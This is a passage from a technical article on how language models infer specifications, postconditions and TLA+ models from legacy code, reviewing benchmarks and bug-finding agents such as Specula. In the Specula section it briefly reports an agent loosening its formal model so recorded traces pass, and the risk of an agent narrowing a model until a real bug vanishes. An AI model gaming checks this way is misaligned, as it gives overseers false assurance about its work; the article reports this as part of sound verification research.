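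GPT-4 caught 35 bugs when it saw the comments without the method's code, and 47 when it also saw the faulty code. Together with StarChat, a smaller open model, it caught 64, or 12.2%. In one case, a comment described a parameter as the number of characters to display per line. GPT-4's postcondition required every line to fit that width, but the code sometimes produced longer lines. In another, the comment said only "a new line with reversed direction". GPT-4 added the geometric requirement that the new direction be the exact negative of the old one, which exposed a loss of precision.

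Showing the model the faulty code helped here because many comments were incomplete, and the code supplied information about types and related methods. Single postconditions compiled 73% of the time with the code and 65% without it. So code can give a model useful context while also misleading it about the rule, which fits the results of Wang and colleagues.

Even a weak postcondition can catch a bug if the wrong result is clearly out of range. One faulty method was supposed to return a starting point for a statistical search but sometimes returned a negative number. GPT-4 wrote a postcondition requiring the result to be at least zero, which exposed the bug. Similarly, "the fee is between 0.00 and 50.00" would catch the overflow that produces a negative fee, but not the error on day 30.

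Daikon did badly on the same kind of task. Endres and colleagues ran it on 101 bugs that either the language models or an earlier neural tool had caught. Its rules distinguished the faulty version from the repaired one in three cases, and in two of those the rule was false in general. This is expected, because Daikon learned its rules from runs of the faulty code.

This experiment had a repaired version of the code to test against, which the owner of a legacy system lacks. Even when GPT-4 could see the code, only 39% of its individual postconditions passed all the tests on the repaired version. On a legacy system, an engineer would see a long list of postconditions that the program violates and have no easy way to separate the real defects from the model's mistakes.

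Comments can also be ambiguous. In a Python exercise, the programmer wanted a function to remove every number that occurs more than once, so that [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] becomes [1, 3, 4]. The description didn't make clear whether to keep one copy of each repeated number. GPT-4 wrote one postcondition for each reading, and only the programmer could choose between them. Using a model to show someone both candidates is probably better than having it guess.

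### Which cues were available

The results differ largely because the models had different information. The triangle program has a descriptive name and does a familiar task, and models have presumably seen many correct versions in training. The faulty check looks wrong to anyone who knows what the program is for. Wang and colleagues' programs solve one-off puzzles and put their main logic in a function called `__solve`, so a model has to work out the intended behavior from the requirement without being misled by code that contradicts it. The Java methods fall in between, with meaningful names but comments of uneven quality.

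For the late fee, each cue would help with some parts of the rule and leave others open:

| Cue | What a model could infer | Where it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Names such as `LateFee` | Customers who pay late owe a fee | The name doesn't settle whether day 30 counts as late |
| A comment such as "charge from day 30" | The code and the comment disagree | The comment may be older than the current policy |
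| Familiarity with billing programs | Late fees often have a minimum balance and a cap | An exemption for one branch looks like a mistake, even if the company agreed to it |
| The written policy | The fee starts on day 30 | The policy may omit an agreement, and the model may still follow the code |

Familiarity is least useful when a company could have set a rule either way. Nobody can work out from general knowledge whether a firm charges on day 30 or day 31, because both are normal. But a model trained on thousands of billing programs may well be able to identify branch 47 as suspicious. The tendency that led GPT-4 to restore the right triangle check could lead a newer model to drop a legitimate exemption.

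### Unstated rules in real software

A test on live software is harder in one way, because nobody knows the right answer in advance. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, built an agent that infers rules from Python code and its documentation and then looks for violations. Property-based testing checks a general rule, such as "sorting puts the elements in order", on many automatically generated inputs. The agent works in five steps:

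1. It reads the code and its documentation, and explores how the rest of the project uses it.
2. It proposes properties that this material supports.
3. It writes a test for each property.
4. It runs the tests and asks itself whether a failure is a real bug or a bad test, and whether a success tested anything. In one case it noticed that its own test had been suppressing every error, removed the fault and found a bug.
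5. It writes a report if it is confident that the bug is real.

The post *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* describes an agent, running on the 2025 model Claude Opus 4.1, that produced 984 bug reports on over 100 packages. The researchers reviewed 50 and found that 56% described valid bugs. When the model also ranked the reports, 86% of the top-scoring ones were valid. In the numerical library NumPy, a function that draws random numbers from a distribution with only positive values sometimes returned negative ones. In another package, a function for cutting a dictionary into pieces kept returning the first piece. The agent caught this by checking whether the pieces together made up the original dictionary.

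Those rules follow from mathematics or from the plain meaning of the operation, so a capable reader can recover them without asking anyone. The agent went wrong when the rule depended on a choice. The `easter()` function in python-dateutil returns a date other than a Sunday for some years under the Julian calendar. Easter always falls on a Sunday, so the agent reported a bug. The maintainers replied that the behaviour was intended and came from the difference between calendar systems. Maaz and colleagues concede that only a library's maintainers can decide the right property in such a case. A model that reported branch 47 as a bug could be wrong in the same way.

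Anthropic returned to the problem in December 2026, testing four ways of using language models to find logic bugs. The simplest methods worked best. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*, describes two of them: having an agent review the source code for flaws, and having a model attempt an informal proof that the program is correct, so that each place where the proof fails suggests a bug. The benchmark consisted of 21 logic bugs that developers had already fixed:

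| Method | Known bugs found, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 |
| Informal proof, with the model inferring the rules | 8 |
| Informal proof, with the rules supplied | 21 |

The jump from eight to 21 is the clearest evidence so far that the hard part is finding the rule. Given the invariants the code should satisfy, the model found every violation. The comparison may slightly overstate how well the last method works, because whoever supplies the rules for a known bug can hardly avoid hinting at it. Even so, the result suggests that an hour spent finding the late-fee policy would help more than a better prompt.

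By Faisal's account, the benchmark runs in the same work turned up 316 other bugs, 189 of them already known or fixed. Informal proofs also exposed more than 100 errors in the part of the Linux kernel that checks small programs, called eBPF programs, before running them. In Rust, Claude found a five-line program that reads memory after the system has freed it, although Rust guarantees that ordinary code can't do this. These are impressive results on mature software, but in each case everyone agrees on the rule. Rust's guarantee is public, and the eBPF checker exists to reject unsafe programs.

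A hypervisor, which keeps virtual machines apart, has a similarly clear purpose. Katsura (2026), in *Combining Agentic AI and Lightweight Formal Methods To Find Bugs*, describes an agent that wrote specifications in C for pKVM, the hypervisor that Android uses. The agent found four substantial, previously unknown bugs, some of which broke the intended rules about which party owns each page of memory. Every bug that the agent called serious turned out to be real, and the work took less than a month of human time. So models can do more than paraphrase code, even in large systems, when the system's purpose largely determines what its rules must be.

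### From contest problems to business code

Contest problems are useful for studying conflicts between a requirement and a program, because each has one right answer and many unintentional human mistakes. Undocumented business code differs from contest problems in ways that shift the results in different directions.

Contest problems differ from legacy systems most in their requirements. A contest problem has to give strangers everything they need to solve it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that industrial requirements are usually vaguer, and many legacy systems have none. The researchers always supplied the requirement with the faulty programs, so their rates don't measure what happens when a model sees only the code. Without the policy, a model would probably produce the misled late-fee rule much more often than these figures suggest.

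The mistakes differ too. A contest entry counts as wrong because it failed the organisers' tests, and it may fail many of them. A defect that remains in a billing program after twenty years is likely to be one that hardly anyone notices, such as a comparison that is off by a day. A model will treat it as deliberate because the rest of the program works. Business programs also depend on databases, other programs and how earlier jobs fill in their fields, whereas the researchers rewrote each contest program as a function that takes inputs and returns a result.

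In other respects business code should be easier. Calculating a fee or a discount usually takes a few comparisons and a multiplication, without the clever loops that the verifier couldn't handle in the contest programs. Names in the code are often informative, and a comment or an error message may preserve part of the rule.

No study described here measures how often models recover arbitrary business rules from faulty code when given no requirement. A company that has kept its code history could get a rough figure for its own system. It would take routines in which someone once corrected a wrong rule, remove any mention of the fix, and have the model write a specification from the version just before the correction. If the specifications usually match the corrected version, the model is inferring the intended rules despite the errors. If they usually match the faulty version, the company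 should expect the model to repeat defects that nobody has found yet.

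## Modelling a whole running system

A precondition and a postcondition describe a single function call. Many old systems run several programs at once, which exchange messages and occasionally crash, and such a system can go wrong even if every function returns the right value. Suppose a nightly job calls `LateFee`, posts the fee to the customer's account and then marks the bill as charged. If the job crashes after posting the fee but before marking the bill, it restarts, finds the bill unmarked and charges the customer again, even though `LateFee` returned the correct amount both times.

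Engineers usually specify such a system as a state machine, which consists of some variables, their starting values and the steps that can change them. The standard language for this is TLA+. For one bill, a TLA+ model of the nightly job might read:

```
VARIABLES fees, marked, step

Init    == fees = 0 /\ marked = FALSE /\ step = "ready"
Post    == step = "ready" /\ marked = FALSE
           /\ fees' = fees + 1 /\ step' = "posted" /\ marked' = marked
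Mark    == step = "posted"
           /\ marked' = TRUE /\ step' = "ready" /\ fees' = fees
Restart == step' = "ready" /\ fees' = fees /\ marked' = marked
Next    == Post \/ Mark \/ Restart

OneFee  == fees <= 1
```

`/\` means "and", `\/` means "or", and `fees'` is the value of `fees` after the step. `Post`, `Mark` and `Restart` are actions, the steps the system can take. A restart can happen at any moment. `OneFee` is the invariant.

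TLA+ treats a system as a set of behaviours, each of which is a sequence of states (Wayne, 2026, *What TLA+ can and can't check*). A behaviour here is a whole run rather than an input-output pair. The model checker TLC works through the states that the actions can reach and tests the invariant in each one. On this model, it stops after `Post`, `Restart`, `Post`, when `fees` is 2, and prints those steps as a counterexample.

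TLC covers only the configuration someone gives it, such as three servers and a few possible values. A proof covers all configurations, but it needs an invariant that every action preserves, much like the loop invariant in Hoare's division program. Suppose the programmers repair the job so that one database transaction both posts the fee and marks the bill. `OneFee` now holds in every reachable state, but posting doesn't always preserve it. An unmarked bill with one fee satisfies `OneFee`, and posting from that state would give two fees. The proof succeeds with a stronger invariant, that `fees` is 1 if the bill is marked and 0 if it isn't.

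Most engineers used to stop at model checking. In *The changing role of finite-state model checking*, Helwer (2026) writes that it gave perhaps 80% of the confidence of a proof for 20% of the effort, and thinks that the automated provers of summer 2026 may have ended that advantage. In *TLAPS-Bench*, which has 265 proof targets, the best language model proved 44.3% of the 70 hardest.

If M is the formal model, a proof about it carries over to the implementation I only when

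Beh(I) ⊆ Beh(M) ⊆ Beh(S)

A prover can establish the second relation, but somebody has to separately establish the first, which is conformance, the agreement between the model and the code.

### Etcd's code and the Raft paper

Etcd is a database that clusters of machines use to store their shared settings. It keeps its copies identical through Raft, a published protocol in which the servers elect a leader. The leader sends new log entries to the other servers and treats an entry as committed once a majority has it. In *Can LLMs model real-world systems in TLA+?*, a May 2026 article for SIGOPS, the operating systems group of the computing society ACM, researchers describe asking Claude for a TLA+ specification of Etcd's Raft code. The result compiled, ran in TLC and looked polished, but it was essentially the specification in the Raft paper's appendix, with very little about Etcd.

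Modelling the Raft paper instead of the system's code is nearly the opposite of copying a defect from the code. When GPT-4 wrote the right triangle rule despite faulty code, its knowledge of triangles helped, because a postcondition should set a standard for the code. A formal model should describe the code, so if it describes the Raft paper instead, a proof about it applies to Raft but not necessarily to the running system.

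The group had built a benchmark, *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025), to tell the two apart. It includes eleven systems, ranging from a 175-line distributed queue to the 5,360-line leader election code in ZooKeeper, a service that helps distributed programs coordinate. For each system, the language model receives the source code and a list of the actions to include and the details to leave out. The benchmark then scores the TLA+ model it writes in four phases. The last column gives the results of the May 2026 rerun, which covered eleven language models.

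| Phase | What it measures | Result in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Whether the TLA+ model compiles | Close to 100% for most |
| Runtime | Share of its actions that TLC can execute without an error | 30% to 92% |
| Conformance | Share of the code's actions that match recorded runs | About 46% on average |
| Invariants | Share of the required properties that hold in the TLA+ model | About 41% on average, from 16% to 81% |

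The averages combine high scores on small systems with much lower scores on large ones. In 2025, language models given a plain prompt scored between 80% and 100% on conformance for a spinlock, a simple lock that a program keeps trying to acquire until it succeeds. On Etcd's Raft code, also with a plain prompt, only Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a valid TLA+ model, and its conformance score was 7.69%. A year later, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still scored only 25% overall on two of the harder systems.

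Cheng, Tang and colleagues also gave the 2025 language models only recorded runs, without the code. None of the resulting TLA+ models passed the runtime phase. This result is discouraging for owners who have only the executable of their old system, though nobody seems to have repeated the test with the stronger language models of late 2026.

### Two mistakes about ZooKeeper

The SIGOPS article works through two errors that Claude Sonnet made in one TLA+ model of ZooKeeper's elections. In the code, each server keeps the votes it has received in a map with one slot per sender, so a sender's new vote overwrites its old one. Sonnet wrote

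recvVotes′ = recvVotes ∪ {newVote}

which keeps both. Formal-methods textbooks often accumulate votes like this, as evidence. But if server 2 votes for itself and then switches to server 3, the code holds one vote from server 2 and the TLA+ model holds two. Any later step that counts votes could then find a majority that doesn't exist.

The other error concerns election rounds. When a ZooKeeper server in round 1 receives a vote from round 2, it first moves its own clock to 2 and then processes the vote. Sonnet fused these steps into one action with the condition

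m.electionEpoch <= logicalClock[s]

This allows the action only if the message's round is no later than the server's. If the message is from round 2 and the server's clock is at 1, the action can't happen, so the TLA+ model never reaches a state that the real system enters in every election.

The errors affect a proof differently. The accumulated votes add behaviours that the code doesn't have, which can cause false alarms or make a true property unprovable. If the proof succeeds anyway, the property also holds for the code, because the code's behaviours are a subset of the model's. The fused steps remove real behaviours, so Beh(I) ⊆ Beh(M) fails and a proof can succeed while the running system breaks the property. For example, if a language model wrote the nightly job's posting and marking as a single action, `OneFee` would be provable and customers would still pay twice.

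### Comparing the model with recorded runs

Trace validation is the usual way to detect such mismatches. Engineers add logging to the code, run it, and check whether the formal model allows the logged behaviour. SysMoBench now cuts each trace into windows, each containing the state before a step, the action, and the state after it. TLC checks each window separately to see whether the TLA+ model's version of the action can get from the first state to the second.

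For the nightly job, one window would start with no fee and an unmarked bill, run `Post`, and end with one fee and the bill still unmarked. The model above allows this, but the fused version fails because its single action would also mark the bill. Since each window belongs to one action, the engineer gets a pass rate for each action and can find the exact step that went wrong.

An action that never ran has no windows. In one test on a read–write lock, the action `AcquireUpReadLock` had none because the recorded runs never called the function behind it, so its score couldn't show whether the TLA+ model was right. Kuppe notes in *Trace Validation* that the method covers only some of the possible executions. Mined rules have the same sampling problem, but it is probably worse for a system of interacting parts because the interesting cases depend on timing. A year of logs from the nightly job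 may not contain a crash in the fraction of a second between posting and marking.

One remedy is to keep checking after deployment. *How we continuously validate formal specifications in production* (Couvrat, 2026) describes how Datadog, a monitoring company, compares live behaviour with its TLA+ specifications. The comparison exposed a subtle bug that ordinary tests had missed. An old system that still runs every night could supply traces for a similar comparison if its owners are willing to add logging.

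A formal model also has to leave things out, which limits what a window can show. If the model represents a log only by its length and the term (a numbered period of leadership) of its last entry, it can't check an action that reads an entry in the middle. Demirbas (2026), in a review of *SysMoBench*, worries that the conformance score may reward line-by-line translation over good abstraction. The concern seems fair, because Cheng, Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a model coarser than the log may fail. Demirbas also notes that most of the benchmark's distributed systems are variations on consensus and leader election, which language models have seen many times. They would not have the same familiarity with a forgotten billing system.

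### How quickly the scores rose

The May averages come from language models working without a specialised tool. The same article reports that Specula, the group's agent for TLA+ modelling, had already reached full conformance and invariant scores on the benchmark's tasks. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Specula*, explain how it works:

1. The agent reads the code, comments, documents, bug reports and revision history, and proposes invariants with evidence for each.
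2. It writes a TLA+ model that keeps the details on which those invariants depend and leaves out the rest.
3. It adds logging to the code, collects traces and repairs the TLA+ model until the model can reproduce them.
4. TLC checks the repaired model against the invariants.
5. For each violation, the agent tries to make the real code misbehave in the same way, without changing the code's logic or planting an illegal state. If it can't, it usually goes back and looks for an error in the TLA+ model or the invariant.

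Trace validation only tests whether the TLA+ model allows what the code did, so an agent can pass by making the model allow more behaviours. Step 4 guards against this. In Apache Kudu, a data store that uses Raft, a server should cut entries from the end of its log only if they conflict with the leader's. The agent's repair made the TLA+ model overwrite them whether or not they conflicted. All the traces passed, but TLC found that a delayed message could now erase a committed entry, which Raft forbids. The agent then corrected the model.

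The agent can also mistake a real bug for a modelling error, in which case it will narrow the TLA+ model until the bug disappears. Cheng, Su and colleagues expect trace validation to reject the narrowed model. But it can do so only if a recorded run reached the state where the bug occurs, and recorded runs seldom reach such states when the bug is rare.

Specula found 249 bugs in 48 open-source systems, 207 of them new. The researchers had reported 89, and developers had so far confirmed 68. A typical system took under four hours and cost $57. One bug was a deadlock, in which threads wait for each other forever, in the GCC compiler's library for parallel programs. It had been there for at least five years. On five of the systems, Specula found 62 bugs using Claude Opus 4.8. The same language model found two by itself and three with the standard TLA+ tools, so most of the improvement came from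 the process of checking and repairing. Specula also needs a capable language model, since it found only 10 of the 62 bugs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

### Proofs about two Raft libraries

Researchers had proved the Raft protocol correct years earlier, but TW Lim's *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* reports bugs in every implementation that the testing company Antithesis had tried. Implementers change the protocol to make it faster or add features that nobody has verified.

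In November 2026 Antithesis went further and tried to prove correct the designs that two widely used Raft libraries actually implement, one from Etcd and one from HashiCorp. *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) describes how Claude Fable 5.2 inferred TLA+ models from the code. People chose which features to model and which scenarios to check, and reviewed the safety properties by hand. The team then alternated between model checking, testing the real libraries and attempting proofs, each of which exposed bugs in the code or gaps in the models. They patched the code and refined the models until the proofs succeeded and every test run conformed to the models.

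The proofs establish Raft's core safety properties, including these three:

- Election Safety: a term never has more than one leader.
- Leader Completeness: once an entry is committed, every later leader has it in its log.
- State-Machine Safety: two servers never apply different entries at the same position in the log.

This was a large advance on the 7.69% of 2025. The models include snapshots and transfers of leadership. For Etcd they also include changes to the set of servers, where the library deliberately departs from the Raft paper. The theorems apply to the designs with the team's fixes and workarounds, so they don't cover unpatched versions. The team proved Beh(M) ⊆ Beh(S) but only tested samples of the link between model and code, Beh(I) ⊆ Beh(M). Antithesis points out that the proofs by Anthropic and Google DeepMind about compiled code avoid this gap but model only a single thread.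 For now, the owner of a system with many interacting machines will probably have to accept a tested link.

### Where the properties come from

Conformance means that a formal model matches the code, defects included, so a conforming model of the nightly job also charges some customers twice. The safety properties that the two Raft libraries had to satisfy came from outside their code, from a protocol that researchers had published and studied for years. The Antithesis work therefore involved proving agreement with a public standard, though this was far harder than checking a file format.

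Having two separate texts is an advantage over tools that generate postconditions from code, which tend to delete or rewrite a correct clause when the code contradicts it. A TLA+ model can match the faulty job exactly while `OneFee` still rules the fault out. But as Wayne points out, you can't verify a property until you have one, so someone has to think of `OneFee` first.

SysMoBench doesn't test this step. People wrote its invariants as templates, each with a description, a formal definition and an example, and a language model only adapted them to the variable names in the TLA+ model. Demirbas considers invariants the hardest part of a specification for both people and AI. In the Specula paper, the agent scored 100% on all four measures for five further systems, but the researchers had written those invariants by hand too. These scores measure how well AI can describe a system, but not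 whether it can work out what the system should do.

When Specula looks for bugs, it does propose its own invariants, and it records the sources it relies on. About 87% of the invariants cite code or comments, 74% cite bug reports and similar discussions, 43% cite earlier fixes, revision history or tests, and only 20% cite documentation or published literature. (An invariant can cite several sources.) The revision history was decisive for the database MongoDB. Raft requires a committed entry to be in durable storage on a majority of servers, but MongoDB can be set to report an entry as committed once a majority holds it in memory, which is faster. An agent that relied on the Raft paper would have reported this as a bug. Specula found the change in which the developers had chosen the weaker guarantee, and used that guarantee as the invariant.

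Specula revised its invariants for 36 of the 48 systems. In SONiC, an operating system for network switches, it began with the rule that the two gateways of a link are never both on standby. TLC kept finding legitimate exceptions, such as the moment when one gateway hands over to the other, and the agent needed four revisions to get the rule right. Each revision made the invariant fit more of what the code does, which is correct if the exceptions are intended but could turn a defect into a rule if they are not. Specula therefore requires evidence before it changes an invariant. According to its documentation, the agent should look for the developers' intent in bug reports, revision history and tests, all of which an in-house billing system from the 1990s may lack.

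A case from June 2026 suggests that a language model can sometimes supply a useful property without a protocol to consult. Erdem (2026), in *An AI wrote its own TLA+ invariant*, gave a tool the code of a small Etcd program, four traces and an empty list of properties. The program takes out a lease, a claim that expires unless the client keeps renewing it. It renews the lease until a success message is waiting in a queue, cancels the lease, and then reads the queue. This message still shows the lease as live, with three seconds left. Etcd numbers its changes, and the message carries number 2 although the cancellation has already returned number 3.

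Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a TLA+ model of the lease and proposed the invariant that, after a cancellation, no message from the queue may carry a number older than the current one. TLC found a violation in six steps, at a cost of about thirty cents. The counterexample matched a still-open bug report from April 2026, which postdated Claude's training data. Erdem then repeated the experiment without the tool, replacing the event names with meaningless labels and asking neutrally which invariants such a system should satisfy. Claude again proposed that nothing after the cancellation should show the lease as it was before, and identified the violation.

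Erdem cautions against concluding too much from one case. The language model knew Etcd's interface, and a number that goes backwards is a well-known warning sign. The test was also easier than finding an unknown bug, because Erdem had written the program to reproduce the reported problem, so every trace contained it. Claude still had to recognise that something was wrong, which a rule miner could not have done from four identical examples. On another program, written to be correct, the tool checked six invariants of its own across 485,401 states and raised no false alarm.

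A language model could plausibly propose `OneFee` for the billing system in the same way, because the code keeps a flag only to prevent a second charge. That would still be a guess, since some companies charge again after another month. The code has no similar hint about day 30, so an invariant that exposes that error has to come from the policy.

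## Testing a candidate specification before the proof

Engineers can test a specification much as they test a program, and it makes sense to do so before the proof, because a successful proof reveals little about the specification. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 7,081 specifications that language models had written for small Rust programs and that Verus, a verifier for Rust, had accepted. It checked whether each one was vacuous, whether it gave the right verdict on example inputs and outputs, and whether it was equivalent to a reference specification. Only 42.3% passed all three checks. Some of the rest were probably flagged wrongly, since a failed attempt to prove two specifications equivalent doesn't show that they differ. But about 24% of the 7,081 were provably vacuous or gave a wrong verdict on a concrete example.

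The checks below run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

### Inputs that satisfy the precondition

The cheapest check takes seconds and requires no knowledge of what the system is for. Suppose a model has written the vacuous late-fee rule, which applies only to bills that are both over 100.00 and under 50.00. An engineer can ask Dafny to prove something false from that precondition:

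```
lemma NoSuchBill(balance: int)
  requires balance > 10000 && balance < 5000
  ensures  false
{ }
```

If Dafny can prove false from the precondition, no bill can meet it. If Dafny fails, the engineer has learned little, because the solver may have stopped without an answer. A better test is to name a real bill that meets the precondition, such as one for 400.00 on day 30 at branch 46. The postcondition needs a similar check, since it is vacuous if it allows every possible fee. Naming one fee that it rejects is enough to rule this out.

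In *VerusEval*, checks of this kind flagged only 104 of the 7,081 specifications, mostly for postconditions that were always true. So language models seldom write completely vacuous specifications, unlike the template tool Houdini. But these checks can't detect a precondition that excludes only the awkward cases. For example, nearly every bill satisfies `requires days != 30`, yet that clause hides the defect completely. The engineer should therefore try the precondition on each boundary in the policy, not just on one typical bill.

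### Good and bad examples

Concrete examples test much more, provided that somebody knows the right answers. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, call a specification complete if it accepts everything the requirement allows, and sound if it accepts nothing else. They test both properties separately for inputs and outputs, which gives four groups of examples:

| Group | Correct verdict | Late-fee example |
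|---|---|---|
| Valid inputs | The precondition accepts | 400.00 on day 30 at branch 46 |
| Invalid inputs | The precondition rejects | A bill from branch −5 |
| Correct results | The postcondition accepts | A fee of 8.00 on that bill of 400.00 |
| Wrong results | The postcondition rejects | A fee of 60.00 on a balance of 3,000.00 at day 45 |

The last fee is wrong because 2% of 3,000.00 is 60.00, but the policy caps the fee at 50.00. A specification that omits the cap will accept it. The weak rule, "the fee is between 0.00 and 50.00", rejects it, so that rule passes every example except the branch −5 example. A second wrong result, a fee of 0.00 on the bill of 400.00, shows that the rule is too weak, because the rule accepts it. The misled rule fails on the correct result because it requires a fee of 0.00 on day 30. Branch 47 can't go into any group until someone finds out what the company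 intended there.

Accepting an invalid input is usually the least harmful failure in a specification. The proof then has to cover more cases than necessary, and it may fail because the specification omits an assumption the program relies on, such as a binary search's assumption that its list is sorted. Rejecting a valid input is worse, because the proof can succeed without guaranteeing anything about that input.

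Agarwal and colleagues built 581 tasks from problems on Codeforces, a programming-contest site. An AI agent reads the problem in English and writes a precondition and a postcondition for Verus. These conditions must give the right verdict on every example. Verus specifications are logical formulas and don't normally run, so the evaluator first tries to prove each verdict. If that is inconclusive, it compiles the specification into ordinary Rust and runs it on the example.

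Codeforces also supplied unusually good examples of invalid inputs and wrong outputs. After a contestant's program has passed the official tests, a rival can submit a "hack", an input designed to break it. If the site rejects the input as invalid, it becomes an invalid-input example. If the input is valid and the program gets it wrong, the program's output becomes a wrong-output example that comes from a real person's plausible mistake.

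The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a fully correct specification for 77.8% of the tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 51.1%. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the best scores today are presumably higher. If the tests had left out the invalid inputs and wrong results, most of which come from hacks, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6%. Nearly a fifth of its specifications accepted every good example but also at least one bad one. In one task, the program must pair numbers that have no common factor. The model's specification required only that the two numbers not both be even, so it accepted 3 and 6.

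Misunderstanding the problem doesn't explain most of these failures. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex write ordinary Python for 187 of the problems whose specifications it had got wrong, and it solved 153. Its specifications were also inconsistent over three attempts, with 75.6% of the tasks right at least once but only 34.8% right every time. An engineer can therefore request several drafts and look for bills on which the drafts give different results.

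Agarwal and colleagues estimate that a few dozen varied examples per group catch most of what a much larger set catches. In another part of *VerusEval*, Wang and colleagues made small deliberate changes to specifications that matched their references. The examples exposed 391 of 394 preconditions that had become too strict, but only 334 of 415 postconditions that had become too loose. Some changes to preconditions escaped because every invalid input in the set broke two rules, so the remaining rule still rejected it. Each bad example should therefore break only one rule. For instance, a late fee of 60.00 on a balance of 3,000.00 at day 10 breaks both the cap and the 30-day rule, so a specification without the cap would still reject it.

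### Altered programs that should fail

A hand-made list of wrong results covers only the mistakes someone thought of. Mutation testing, the method behind FormalBench's planted faults, generates mistakes mechanically. A tool makes a small change to the program, such as replacing `<` with `<=` or deleting a line, and runs the verifier on the altered version, called a mutant. If the verifier still accepts it, the specification does not constrain whatever changed.

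Ji (2023), in *Finding False Assurance in Formal Verification of Software Systems*, illustrates this with a function that adds 1 to every number in a list. Its specification requires each number in the result to be one more than the number at the same position in the input. A mutant that also drops the last number still satisfies the specification, because the specification doesn't fix the length of the result.

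Specifications leave some things open on purpose, so a surviving mutant isn't always a problem. Ji's tool, FAST, runs each survivor on the program's existing tests. If a test fails, somebody evidently cared about the behaviour that the specification leaves out. Ji and Xu argue in *Finding Specification Blind Spots via Fuzz Testing* that this works because the specification, the code and the tests all derive from the same business requirements. Ideally different people write them, so the same mistake is unlikely to appear in all three. In large programs, random changes rarely survive, so FAST keeps the mutants that cause the fewest verification errors and alters them again.

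FAST helped confirm 13 gaps in the specification of Diem, a blockchain payment system, and 21 in that of s2n, Amazon's implementation of the protocol that secures web connections. Dedicated teams of formal-methods experts wrote both specifications, so careful human authors evidently leave gaps too, and a mechanical search can find some of them.

Mutation testing measures only how tightly a specification constrains the program. On the late-fee program, it exposes the weak rule, because a program that always returns 0 still passes. But the misled rule gets a perfect score if it states the exact fee the code computes for every bill, because it then rejects every mutant that changes any fee. Those mutants include the one that replaces `days <= 30` with `days < 30`, the change that would fix the bug.

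With the faithful rule, the original program instead fails and the repaired mutant passes. So it may be worth testing a few mutants even when an old program fails its specification. A mutant that passes is a candidate repair and shows exactly which comparison is in dispute.

A mutant can also fail verification just because the proof was too hard, which makes the specification look stronger than it is. Yang and colleagues avoid this when testing specifications written for Rocq. They run the mutants and keep ten outputs per problem that differ from the original program's. The specification should reject these outputs, so a proof that it accepts one shows that it is too weak. A failed proof is inconclusive, but a proof about one concrete case is usually much easier than a proof about a whole program.

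### Translation back into English

If a written requirement exists, a model can compare the specification with it. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue in *claimcheck* that showing a model both texts and asking whether they agree biases it towards agreement. Suppose the requirement is to sort a list and the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy that specification, but a model primed by reading "sort a list" may miss this.

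One tool uses two models to check a specification against its requirement. The first is given only the specification and describes it in plain English. The second is given the requirement and this description, but not the specification, and decides whether the two describe the same behavior. In one test, the requirement was to remove the front element of an array, but the specification had the wrong range. The first model wrote that the result contained all the elements except the last one, and the second model spotted the conflict.

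The description of the incorrect late-fee rule might read, "A fee is due only when a bill is more than 30 days overdue, and branch 47 never charges one." A billing clerk who can't read Dafny could easily spot the mistake by comparing this with the policy, which says "at least 30 days overdue".

Amster and colleagues tested the method on 3,234 pairs of requirements and specifications in four formal languages. About a third of the specifications were faithful but reworded, so a model couldn't score well just by noticing edits. Each score below is the average of the percentage of faithful specifications the method accepted and the percentage of faulty ones it caught. The checklist names harmless rewordings and common kinds of mismatch.

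| Language | One model sees both texts | The same, with a checklist | claimcheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 84.0 | 88.9 | 93.1 |
| Isabelle | 81.5 | 85.3 | 91.3 |
| Lean | 79.7 | 83.2 | 87.9 |
| Rocq | 79.6 | 83.0 | 88.0 |

Most of the gain over the checklist comes from fewer false alarms. The share of faulty specifications caught rose slightly for Dafny, from 92.3% to 94.5%, but fell for Lean, from 95.9% to 88.4%. The checklist is therefore better for Lean users whose main fear is proving the wrong theorem. Hiding the requirement from the first model does seem to help, since letting the model see it reduced the share of faulty specifications caught by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points.

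The advantage also shrinks as models improve. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 91.4 and 94.8 when it saw both texts. With the checklist, it came within a point of a version of claimcheck in which the second model also sees the specification. Amster and colleagues mention an earlier comparison on model-written Lean statements, in which back-translation did clearly worse than direct judging. Back-translation's lasting value may be that it produces a text for people to read.

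### A second model as judge

Asking a model for a verdict takes almost no effort, so people will rely on it, and its error rate is worth working out. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex judge the 527 of its own specifications that compiled, and compared its verdicts with those of the examples:

| | Passed every example | Failed an example | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge approved | 310 | 49 | 359 |
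| Judge rejected | 26 | 142 | 168 |
| Total | 336 | 191 | 527 |

The judge missed 49 of the 191 faulty specifications, or 26%. For someone who holds an approved specification, the relevant figure is the share of approvals that were wrong, which was 49 out of 359, or about 14%. Before judging, 36% of the specifications were faulty, so approval does make a specification more likely to be correct, but one wrong specification in seven is far too many for a payroll system. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because some of the other 310 approved specifications may have faults that no example exposed.

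The 14% also depends on how many of the specifications were faulty. If 60 out of 100 were faulty, a judge with the same error rates would approve about 52, and 15 of those, nearly 30%, would be wrong. Specifications for an undocumented system could easily be that bad. The judge was right in 142 of its 168 rejections, so its rejections were about as reliable as its approvals. An engineer should read every rejection.

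GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own work here and may have repeated its own misreadings, so a different model would probably be a better judge. The score also depends on what the judge compares the specification with. In *VerusEval*, a judge that compared accepted specifications with the code gave them an average of 0.93 out of 1. When it compared them with reference specifications, the average was 0.78, and Verus could prove only 46.8% equivalent to their references. A judge that sees only the late-fee program has no basis for rejecting `days > 30`.

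### Expert review and missing clauses

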